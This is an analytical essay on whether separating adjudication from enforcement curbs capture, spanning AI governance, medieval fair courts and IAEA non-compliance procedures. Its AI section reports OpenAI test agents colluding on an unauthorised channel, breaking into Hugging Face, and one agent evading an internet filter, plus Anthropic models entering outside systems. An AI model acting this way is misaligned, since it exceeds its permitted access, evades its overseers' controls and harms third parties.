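*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53, a binding 2025 law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Developers do not have to report near misses, and the law has no way to combine related incidents that are too small to count individually.

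Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can ask a court for a civil penalty but cannot impose one. As in the EU, a captured official would shield a guilty company more reliably than punish an innocent one. But in California a judge has to agree before a company pays anything, while in the EU the company has to appeal against a fine the Commission has already imposed.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. The roles were separate, since the certifier would have judged a model's safety in advance and a court would have decided on damages later, but the certifier's opinion could have decided the court case. Developers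 would therefore have had good reason to look for a lenient certifier, and the public would have depended on the Attorney General to withdraw that certifier's designation.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have accepted complaints about them. An auditor who approved everything would have risked a public record of complaints. That risk would have partly offset the auditor's wish to keep a client, though less than having someone other than the client choose the auditor.

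### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, a large group of its AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

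Outsiders did a substantial part of the fact-finding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published its own report on the same day.

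This was far more detail than a regulator could have gathered from outside. But METR could study the agents' messages and reasoning only through OpenAI's records, and OpenAI did not have to invite an investigator. Another company could have refused to let one in, or shared only part of its logs.

Nobody, independent or otherwise, had the authority to decide whether OpenAI had broken a rule. METR and Redwood could describe what happened and why, but they could not rule that the company had breached a legal duty. The White House Accord did not yet exist, and the Commission could not open formal investigations under the AI Act until 2 August.

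OpenAI decided on the consequences itself. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

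These pauses delayed OpenAI's most valuable work, and the company imposed them faster than any government acted. But OpenAI also decided how long each pause lasted and when its safeguards were good enough. The September incident occurred less than a month after OpenAI lifted the August restrictions. An outside judge might have made the same mistake, but would not have lost money each day the pause continued.

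On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it had also opened an industry-wide probe that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it was probably not a response to the incident. The FTC mainly polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has no specific rule against losing control of an AI agent, but it could perhaps treat a broken public promise about safety as deception. If so, the accord may have some legal force after all, because it is a set of public promises.

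### The Commission's first steps

The Commission began using its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set, about safety, security and outside testing, went to developers that the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

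In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had disclosed three such cases. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had misconfigured an exercise, giving the model real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. The model then got into three organisations' systems, partly through weak passwords.

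The Commission later sent more questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, these included how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

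Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no public body had formally accused OpenAI of a breach. That is slow, but it is not evidence of regulatory capture. The Commission's powers were new, and an investigator who wants a finding to survive an appeal has good reason to be careful. In the first few months, however, outsiders can hardly tell a careful investigation from a reluctant one.

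The law is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI might also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for an attack that happened three weeks before the power to fine began, even though the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

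A judge could accept either argument in good faith. A Commission worried about American retaliation could also use either one as a respectable reason to close the case, and a legal reason is much harder to attack than an open concession to the United States. A separate adjudicator would have to interpret the same exemption but would be less likely to consider tariffs.

In an open letter, three civil-society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to use every available measure, from testing models to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that the letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The most demanding duties under the AI Act currently depend on what developers declare about themselves. More capacity would help whether or not the EU changed who judges breaches,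 since any judge would need better evidence than developers' own declarations.

### Evaluation bodies that cannot act

Other governments have copied the fact-finding much more than the enforcement. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU. They read the legal texts and recorded who must do what in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Their data run to 30 July 2026.

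Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample was set up without the power to act on its findings.

An inspector with no power to punish may still be a sound design, because developers may cooperate with it more and another authority could act on its findings. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, described nineteen unauthorized actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs. Developers might share less with the institute if each such finding could lead to a fine.

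Often no other authority has a rule to apply. Four in five of the institutions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI as a legal category, and their powers mostly cover businesses that use or sell AI rather than those that train it. Prohibitions address the uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so an authority usually has to wait for harm before it can step in. If evaluators in one of these countries found that an American model could help someone build a biological weapon, they could publish a warning and ask the developer to fix the problem, but nobody could impose a penalty. A dominant company would therefore not need to influence anyone to avoid one.

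The survey is a working paper that excludes defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments, and the team used AI to help extract much of the material. It counts provisions but does not measure whether governments apply them, so it may overstate what the rules achieve. Several countries are still drafting laws, and Kenya's and Nigeria's proposals include some of the strictest duties for developers in the sample.

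The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty in this group. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, none of them African.

A Conference of the Parties follows up on the convention. Governments report to it on what they have done, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems of interpretation and help settle disputes, but otherwise the governments involved must resolve a dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on. The conference has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A powerful member would gain little by controlling the conference, since that member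 can already ignore recommendations it dislikes.

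## The law merchant: a judge with no power to punish

A judge who cannot punish anyone can still change how people behave if others act on the rulings. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, worked out when this is enough to keep people honest. They based their model on the law merchant, the commercial rules of medieval Europe, and on the fairs of Champagne, where traders from Flanders and Italy often dealt with people they hardly knew. The judge in the model can rule against a cheat but cannot seize his goods or jail him. The other traders punish him by refusing to deal with anyone who has not paid a judgment. The design therefore separates judging from punishment and leaves enforcement to the whole community.

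### Why reputation needs help

Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, both earn nothing, and this outcome can also represent a refusal to trade. In a single deal, a trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other side does.

Traders who know one another's history can solve this problem without a judge. Each trader cheats any partner who broke the rules in the previous round, even if the victim was someone else. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this keeps everyone honest if future trade is valuable enough, even when no two traders ever meet twice. But if traders know only about their own deals and no pair meets twice, everyone cheats every time.

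Keeping every trader informed about every deal would be expensive, and it would not be enough. Traders also need a reason to check on their partners, report a fraud after the money is gone, and boycott a cheat who offers them a good deal.

### The six steps

In the model, every deal goes through the same steps:

1. **Query.** Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
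2. **Trade.** The two traders deal with each other, honestly or not.
3. **Appeal.** A trader can accuse the other of cheating, at a cost, but only after having made a query in the first step.
4. **Judgment.** The judge, who at this stage of the analysis is always honest and correct, awards damages to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. **Payment.** The cheat chooses whether to pay.
6. **Record.** The judge keeps a permanent record of unpaid judgments and reveals them to anyone who makes a query.

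A trader with an unpaid judgment can no longer get honest deals. Partners shun him to protect themselves, because they expect someone with nothing left to lose to cheat them. Traders also have a selfish reason to query the judge before a deal, since a trader who skips the query cannot appeal and a partner can safely cheat him. The victim does not have to be strong enough to punish the cheat, whereas a state that wins a world trade dispute must retaliate by itself.

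### When a cheat will pay

Theorem 3 of the paper gives the exact condition for this to be an equilibrium, in which no trader gains by behaving differently while the others follow the rules:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The values below come from the last row of the paper's table of examples, except that J is worked out from the others.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Cost of a query | 0.33 |
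| δ | Value today of 1 earned in the next period; higher when trade is more frequent | 0.9 |
| α | Earnings from cheating an honest partner | 7 |
| C | Cost of an appeal to the victim | 3 |
| J | Damages the victim receives | 3 |
| f(J) | Cost to the cheat of paying J | 6 |
| f(C) | Cost to a payer of handing over an amount equal to C | 6 |

The left side of the condition is the present value of all the cheat's future honest trade, after paying for queries. He will pay a judgment only if it costs him no more than that. The right side sets two minimums for the judgment. It must cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or cheating would still be profitable after he paid. It must also bring the victim at least C, or the victim would not appeal. The judge therefore has to choose an amount high enough to deter cheating but low enough that a cheat would rather pay than leave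 the market.

In the example, the left side is 0.67 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.03. Cheating brings in an extra 6, so the judgment must cost the cheat at least 6. Half of any transfer is lost, perhaps because a trader has to sell land or goods in a hurry, so a payment that costs the cheat 6 gives the victim 3. This is just enough to cover the appeal, and the condition is narrowly met.

The 6 has to be f(J), the payer's cost, although the paper lists it under "Penalty or Judgment" and describes it in the text as the judgment itself. If the judgment were 6, the cheat would have to give up 12 for the victim to receive 6. He would leave instead, and the condition would fail.

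When the condition holds, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for appeals or damages. Traders pay only for queries, which leaves each of them with 0.67 per period instead of 1.

### A trader who can afford to be shunned

In the paper, a shunned trader earns nothing for ever. The model changes considerably if we add a dominant trader who still earns *v* per period when everyone else shuns him. This extension is not in the paper. He might control a market elsewhere, or exchange goods on the spot, where nobody has to trust a promise.

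He now loses only 1 − Q − *v* per period when he is shunned, so the left side of the condition becomes (1 − Q − *v*)δ/(1 − δ). With *v* = 0.3, it falls from 6.03 to 0.37 × 9 = 3.33. This is less than the 6 he would lose by paying the judgment, so he will not pay.

The judge cannot solve this by reducing the judgment. A judgment that cost the dominant trader 3.33 would leave him with nearly half of his extra profit from cheating. The victim would receive about 1.67, less than the cost of the appeal, and so would never bring the case.

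The paper's example only just satisfies the inequality, and even *v* = 0.01 would break it. More frequent trade would make the system sturdier. If δ were 0.95, the left side would be 7.03 with *v* = 0.3, and the dominant trader would pay. His incentive to pay comes from what he would lose by leaving the market, so a rich trader who depends on it may be easier to discipline than a poorer one who does not.

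His independence can also hurt him. Partners who know he would ignore a judgment will refuse to trade with him from the start, so he will earn 0.3 per period instead of 0.67. He would do better if he could credibly promise to pay, for example by leaving a deposit worth about 2.67 that he would lose if he ignored a judgment. But whoever held the deposit would have the power to punish him, which the judge in the model lacks.

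Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which does not fully account for trade outside a single centre. They suggest that merchants could have cheated at a smaller fair and then returned to Champagne with their rights there intact. For those merchants, Champagne provided the *v*.

### Dishonest judges

A later part of the paper lets the judge demand bribes. The judge threatens to report falsely that a trader with a clean record has an unpaid judgment, which would be a wrongful sanction. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if each expects one payment to lead to endless further demands. A trader who refuses a demand makes no query and sits out one period, so the judge loses the query fee and gains nothing from the threat.

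This defence works only if α is no greater than Q + (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges the condition in the paper's Theorem 4. With the values above, the limit is 0.33 + 6.03 = 6.36, but α is 7. A trader who refused to pay the bribe could expect future profits worth 6.03. One who paid it, cheated the next partner and then left the market would earn 6.67 minus the bribe, so he would pay any bribe below 0.64. So the parameters that keep traders honest under an honest judge do not protect them from a corrupt one. Slightly more frequent trade, with δ at 0.91, would restore the defence.

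Theorem 4 does not cover shielding, in which the judge hides a guilty trader's record in return for a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of corruption to prevent. The trader could then make 6.67 by cheating the next partner and give the judge a share. The trader and the judge would both profit, so neither would have a reason to complain. The partner would learn that the record was false only after losing money.

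Dividing the power to punish among hundreds of traders does little to protect anyone from a corrupt judge, because they all treat the same record as binding. The same weakness appeared in the two-body arithmetic.

### When people disagree about what counts as cheating

Everyone in the law merchant model agrees on what cheating is. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) drops this assumption. Its model has two buyers and a seller who can sometimes save money by cutting corners. Each buyer has a private view, which the others cannot predict, of which shortcuts are wrong. If a buyer complains, an institution with no power to punish publicly classifies the act as wrongful or not. Each buyer then decides separately whether to stop buying for one period.

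It may take both buyers to deter a seller from cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the seller charges 10 and doing the job properly costs 6, so an honest sale earns 4 and cheating saves 6. If only the victim stops buying, the seller loses 4 in the next period and still comes out ahead. If both stop, the seller loses 8, which is worth 7.2 today with a discount factor δ of 0.9. The second buyer therefore has to give up a useful purchase because of a wrong done to someone else, even though the buyers in this model do not care about each other.

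The second buyer joins the boycott to keep the threat of future boycotts credible. Buying as usual would show the others that this buyer no longer supports the institution's rulings, and nobody would expect a joint boycott again. Suppose the good is worth 15 to this buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat one time in five. An average purchase is then worth 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2, which the buyer gives up by boycotting. If the institution condemns a share *r* of the acts that the buyer considers wrong, the buyer gains 3*r* from deterrence in each later period, or 27*r* in total. A buyer who is sure that the other will join should therefore take part if *r* is above about 7 per cent.

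If the good is worth 30 to the buyer, a buyer who skips a purchase loses 14, and *r* has to be above about 26 per cent. The more buyers depend on the seller, the more closely the rulings must match their own views before they will act on the rulings. A dominant seller is therefore harder to punish, even if the judge is honest.

Hadfield and Weingast need several assumptions for this result:

- Everyone can see what the seller did.
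- The rulings are public and clear, and stable enough for people to predict the next one.
- The institution has no stake in the outcome.
- Each buyer expects the rulings to match their own views often enough, and thinks it likely that the other does too.

The rules only have to serve the buyers whom the boycott needs. Hadfield and Weingast note that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the institution can ignore wrongs against a peasant. By the same reasoning, a dominant buyer can insist on rules that suit him, without bribing anyone, because any boycott would fail if he refused to join.

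### Dividing what regulators know

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) asks whether dividing a regulator's work makes corruption less likely when all the regulators are self-interested. It builds on a theory in which a supervisor learns something about a firm or a worker and might hide it in return for a bribe. *規制における統合と分離および結託防止メカニズム* (有馬, 2000) explains that the economist Jean Tirole showed how the person in charge can write a contract that gives the supervisor no reason to collude. Roughly, the contract has to make reporting honestly at least as rewarding as taking a bribe to stay silent.

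Dividing the work between regulators can reduce the reward needed to keep them honest. As a simplified example, suppose a firm wants to hide two facts. Hiding one is worth 4 to the firm if the other comes out, and 6 if the other stays hidden, so hiding both is worth 10. A single regulator who knows both facts can ask for a bribe of up to 10. If two regulators know one fact each, neither can be sure what the other will report, so each can ask for only 4 if the firm is to accept in every case. Rewards totalling 8 are then enough to keep both honest.

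Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making only "safe" offers, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, two regulators who each gambled on asking for 6 might need rewards totalling 12, more than the single regulator needs. If the two shared their information, they could again ask for 10 between them.

This theory also assumes that someone above the regulators wants the truth and can pay for it. A national government can sometimes fill that role, but sovereign states have nobody above them. The regulators divide information and tasks between themselves, and neither has to be the judge or the enforcer. The result therefore supports giving separate bodies different evidence more than it supports separating the judge from the enforcer.

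Separation can also make regulation less efficient. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compares one regulator with two that act in turn. With two, the regulated firm gains less from its private information, but the economy uses its resources less efficiently.

### The courts at the real fairs

*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) argues that the law merchant model gets the history wrong. The six annual fairs rotated among four towns and dominated European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie find no private judges there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and towns and religious houses ran others. By the 1170s, the counts had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could fine traders, confiscate their goods and jail them.

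This design combined judging with punishment, because the wardens could both rule on a debt and seize the debtor's property. Litigants could appeal to higher courts, and foreign traders could often choose between a count's court and a town's. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition gave the courts a reason to be impartial.

Milgrom and colleagues concede some of this, noting that traders at the fairs did not have to make queries and that the authorities controlled who could enter and jailed the cheats they caught. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a debtor who had left Champagne might pay to avoid losing the profits of future fairs, which is the main mechanism in the model. So the model may describe absconders fairly well, but it does not show that the fairs could have worked without coercive courts.

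The wardens had no such power outside Champagne and relied on other authorities for enforcement there. After about 1260, they wrote to the authorities of the town where a debtor lived and asked them to seize his goods or send him back. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under that town's jurisdiction from the fairs.

Florence delayed one request for four years, and its authorities once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. In a case of 1299–1300, the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine merchant over a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the merchant's account and decided that the merchant owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants. Whether the mayor was right or was shielding the Florentine, the ban would have punished Londoners who had nothing to do with the debt.

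Traders could also get around a ban. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite one, and in 1302 the bishop of Paris paid some Italian firms a modest sum to lift a ban against his subjects. Edwards and Ogilvie think bans still helped a little, since creditors were willing to pay for the procedure. But they find no evidence that anyone used bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, when the fairs had already flourished for eighty years.

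The fairs' ruler eventually did more damage than absconding debtors. The counts of Champagne had earned a large income from the fairs and treated foreign traders equally. The French crown, which took over Champagne in 1285, wanted money and control of Flanders. In 1291, it arrested Italian merchants and released them only after they agreed to pay large sums. In January 1297, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair of Lagny and sold their goods. Some of the victims then could not pay their debts because the crown had taken their property, and they received fair-bans for failing to pay.

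Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. The crown had the income of a whole kingdom, so in the extended model it probably had a much higher *v* than the counts. Traders could punish it only by going elsewhere, and many moved their business to Bruges. After about 1315, the crown tried repeatedly to revive the fairs, but it kept the restrictions on wool exports that had helped drive the Italians away. By then war was also spreading across Europe and making the overland routes more dangerous. The last important group of Italian merchants left in 1350.

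## Nuclear safeguards: the IAEA finds a breach, the Security Council punishes it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, can find that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, but only the United Nations Security Council can order all other states to impose serious sanctions. The fair-wardens of Champagne were in a similar position when they ruled against a merchant in London, because they needed the mayor to act on the ruling.

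Most of these obligations come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The same five states can veto Security Council decisions, so any of them can block punishment for breaking a promise that they did not have to make. A veto usually protects an ally of the state that casts it.

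### Article XII.C: from the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to correct it at once and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* points out that the Board can take these steps together or one after another. Article XII.C sets no deadline for the Board's report, so the Board can find a state in non-compliance and delay telling the Security Council.

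If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can itself suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. It can also recommend suspending a persistent offender's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where all members sit. These penalties could hurt a state that depends on the agency's help, but not one that already has its own enrichment plants.

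Trade bans, arms embargoes and asset freezes need a Security Council resolution, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A finding of breach therefore brings no sanctions by default, and any one of the five permanent members can block them.

### Judges who represent governments

The Board consists of 35 states, represented by diplomats who vote for their governments. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the states because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The statute forbids the agency's staff to take outside instructions but does not apply the same rule to the governors. The staff are not fully independent either, because the Director General is under the Board's control.

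Adjudication is therefore political. Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and voted against doing so in 2026. In the meantime, the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but Russia's need for Iranian weapons had also changed. Unlike a court, a government on the Board does not have to publish reasons that reconcile two such decisions.

But no state has a veto on the Board, which decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. To shield an ally there, a great power must win over many other governments, and Russia and China have lost every recent vote on Iran. In the Security Council, a permanent member can shield an ally with its veto alone.

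### Iran from 2005 to 2015

In September 2005, after more than two years of investigating Iran's undeclared nuclear work, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. It did not report Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, when it voted 27 to 3 to do so, with 5 abstentions. The delay allowed more time for diplomacy and probably helped win over Russia and China, which had abstained in September.

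The Security Council then passed six resolutions in four years.

| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Banned nuclear and missile supplies, froze assets and set up a sanctions committee |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
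| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | Added travel bans and cargo inspections |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | 15, 0, 0 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and set up a panel of experts |

No permanent member voted against any of the resolutions on Iran. Russia and China used their veto power to bargain, and Resolution 1737 exempted supplies for the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr. Every step of Article XII.C worked, though slowly, and Iran kept enriching uranium throughout this period.

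On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The American ambassador said the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), would cut Iran's centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 per cent. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal on 20 July in Resolution 2231.

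### Snapback: a veto that cannot shield

The western governments had one obvious worry about the deal. If the Security Council lifted the sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto their return. Resolution 2231 solves this by reversing the question on which the Council votes. The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the procedure, known as "snapback":

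1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

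The state that gave the notification can stop the process by telling the Council that Iran has resolved the issue.

Russia can veto a resolution that imposes sanctions, but under snapback the only resolution on the table keeps them lifted. A Russian veto would bring the sanctions back. (World trade disputes and the EU's budget rules also use reversed voting.)

The procedure protects an innocent state much less well. In the earlier example of a council with five vetoes, a guilty state escaped with probability 0.67 and an innocent one was punished with probability 0.0003. If the elected members go along with the permanent ones, snapback swaps these figures, because in 2015 any of the five could notify the Council and then veto the resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. An innocent Iran would therefore have lost its sanctions relief with probability 0.67.

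The clause has this effect because the notifying state needs only to believe that Iran has broken the deal. Neither the IAEA's Board nor a court has to agree. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own dispute procedures first. The main restraint on a false accusation was Iran's warning, recorded in the resolution, that it would stop keeping its commitments if the sanctions returned.

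The first attempt to use snapback failed because most Council members did not accept that the United States could trigger it. The United States notified the Council in August 2020, although it had left the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, the Council's president took no action, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. Even an automatic sanction therefore needed some agreement about who could trigger it.

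### June 2025: a finding, then an attack

On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to account for during years of investigation (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Board did not yet report Iran to the Security Council. The resolution deferred decisions on the timing and content of the report that the statute requires (UK government, 2025).

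Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's foreign minister later complained to the Board's members about how quickly the attacks had followed the resolution. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that he asked whether the agency was again being used as political cover. A campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. But the finding may have affected the timing, and it made the attack easier to justify.

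Neither attacker had permission from the Security Council, so separating judging from punishing did not stop two strong states from punishing Iran themselves. The attacks may also have made honest judging harder, because a governor who expects a finding to lead to air strikes has a reason to vote against it even when the evidence is good.

### Snapback in use

The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August, arguing that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019 and restricted inspections.

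According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against and two abstained. The western powers did not need their vetoes, because the resolution was five votes short of the nine it needed. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal's term by six months to allow more talks, and lost by the same margin. The governments that had voted against keeping the sanctions lifted considered them back in force from the night of 27 September.

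Russia and China made three objections:

- The Europeans had broken the deal themselves, so they had no right to enforce it.
- They had not used all of the deal's procedures for settling disputes.
- Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the Council's role.

The expiry argument depends on the other two. Paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned, so the date matters only if the snapback in September was invalid. The text favours the Europeans on the dispute procedures, because it encourages the parties to use them but does not require it. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is stronger as a matter of fairness. China argued that the American withdrawal and the sanctions that followed had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits and left it no choice but to scale back its compliance. The British ambassador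 answered that the resolution required only a notification.

No court has ruled on this, and each government has decided for itself. Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In November, the UK government (2025) told the IAEA's Board that the six resolutions were legally binding again and that the agency should report whether Iran was complying with them.

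### Sanctions without anyone to watch them

Snapback could restore the sanctions, but it could not put in place the people who are supposed to monitor them. The committee set up by Resolution 1737 needs a chair, and the Council appoints chairs by consensus. The dispute over this post held up appointments to all of the Council's committees. By August 2026, the delay had lasted eight months, and the ten elected members and five incoming ones called it the longest in the Council's history (The National, 2026).

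The western members could still win procedural votes, to which the veto does not apply. On 9 June 2026, the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to meet on the committee's work. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) noted beforehand that no briefer was expected.

The panel of experts was easier to block because, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, it has a fixed term and the committee does not. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the panel's mandate. The Iranian news site Tabnak gives the vote as 11 in favour, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Snapback therefore failed by the standard of Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at an American think tank, who had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge its success by whether its supporters could recreate this panel.

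Russia also had a direct interest in the result. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Iran had exported arms to Russia and that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). These are one side's accusations, but an expert panel would have been the obvious body to check them. Waltz said the United States would form a panel outside the UN and invite other countries to join. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* notes that he did not say how it would work. Such a panel could publish evidence, but Russia and China could dismiss it as the work of Iran's enemies.

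### The position in late 2026

A wider war began on 28 February 2026 with new American and Israeli attacks. In June, the Board demanded information about the bombed sites and the missing uranium. On 9 September, almost fifteen months after its finding, it reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral with Niger, can veto it. It is also unclear how much the Council could add, because the western powers already regard the old sanctions as binding, while Russia and China consider the Council's work on the subject finished.

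Meanwhile, the fact-finding has largely stopped. Inspectors visited the Bushehr reactor in September but no other site. According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency inspected Iranian sites almost daily before the June 2025 attacks.

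Iran's ambassador has said that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports Iran's argument that monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under threat of attack. The argument is convenient for a government that may have something to hide, but it is not absurd. Inspectors record where the nuclear material is, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for air strikes. An American offer of $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work has made the suspicion worse, since Iran says the money could tempt inspectors to spy.

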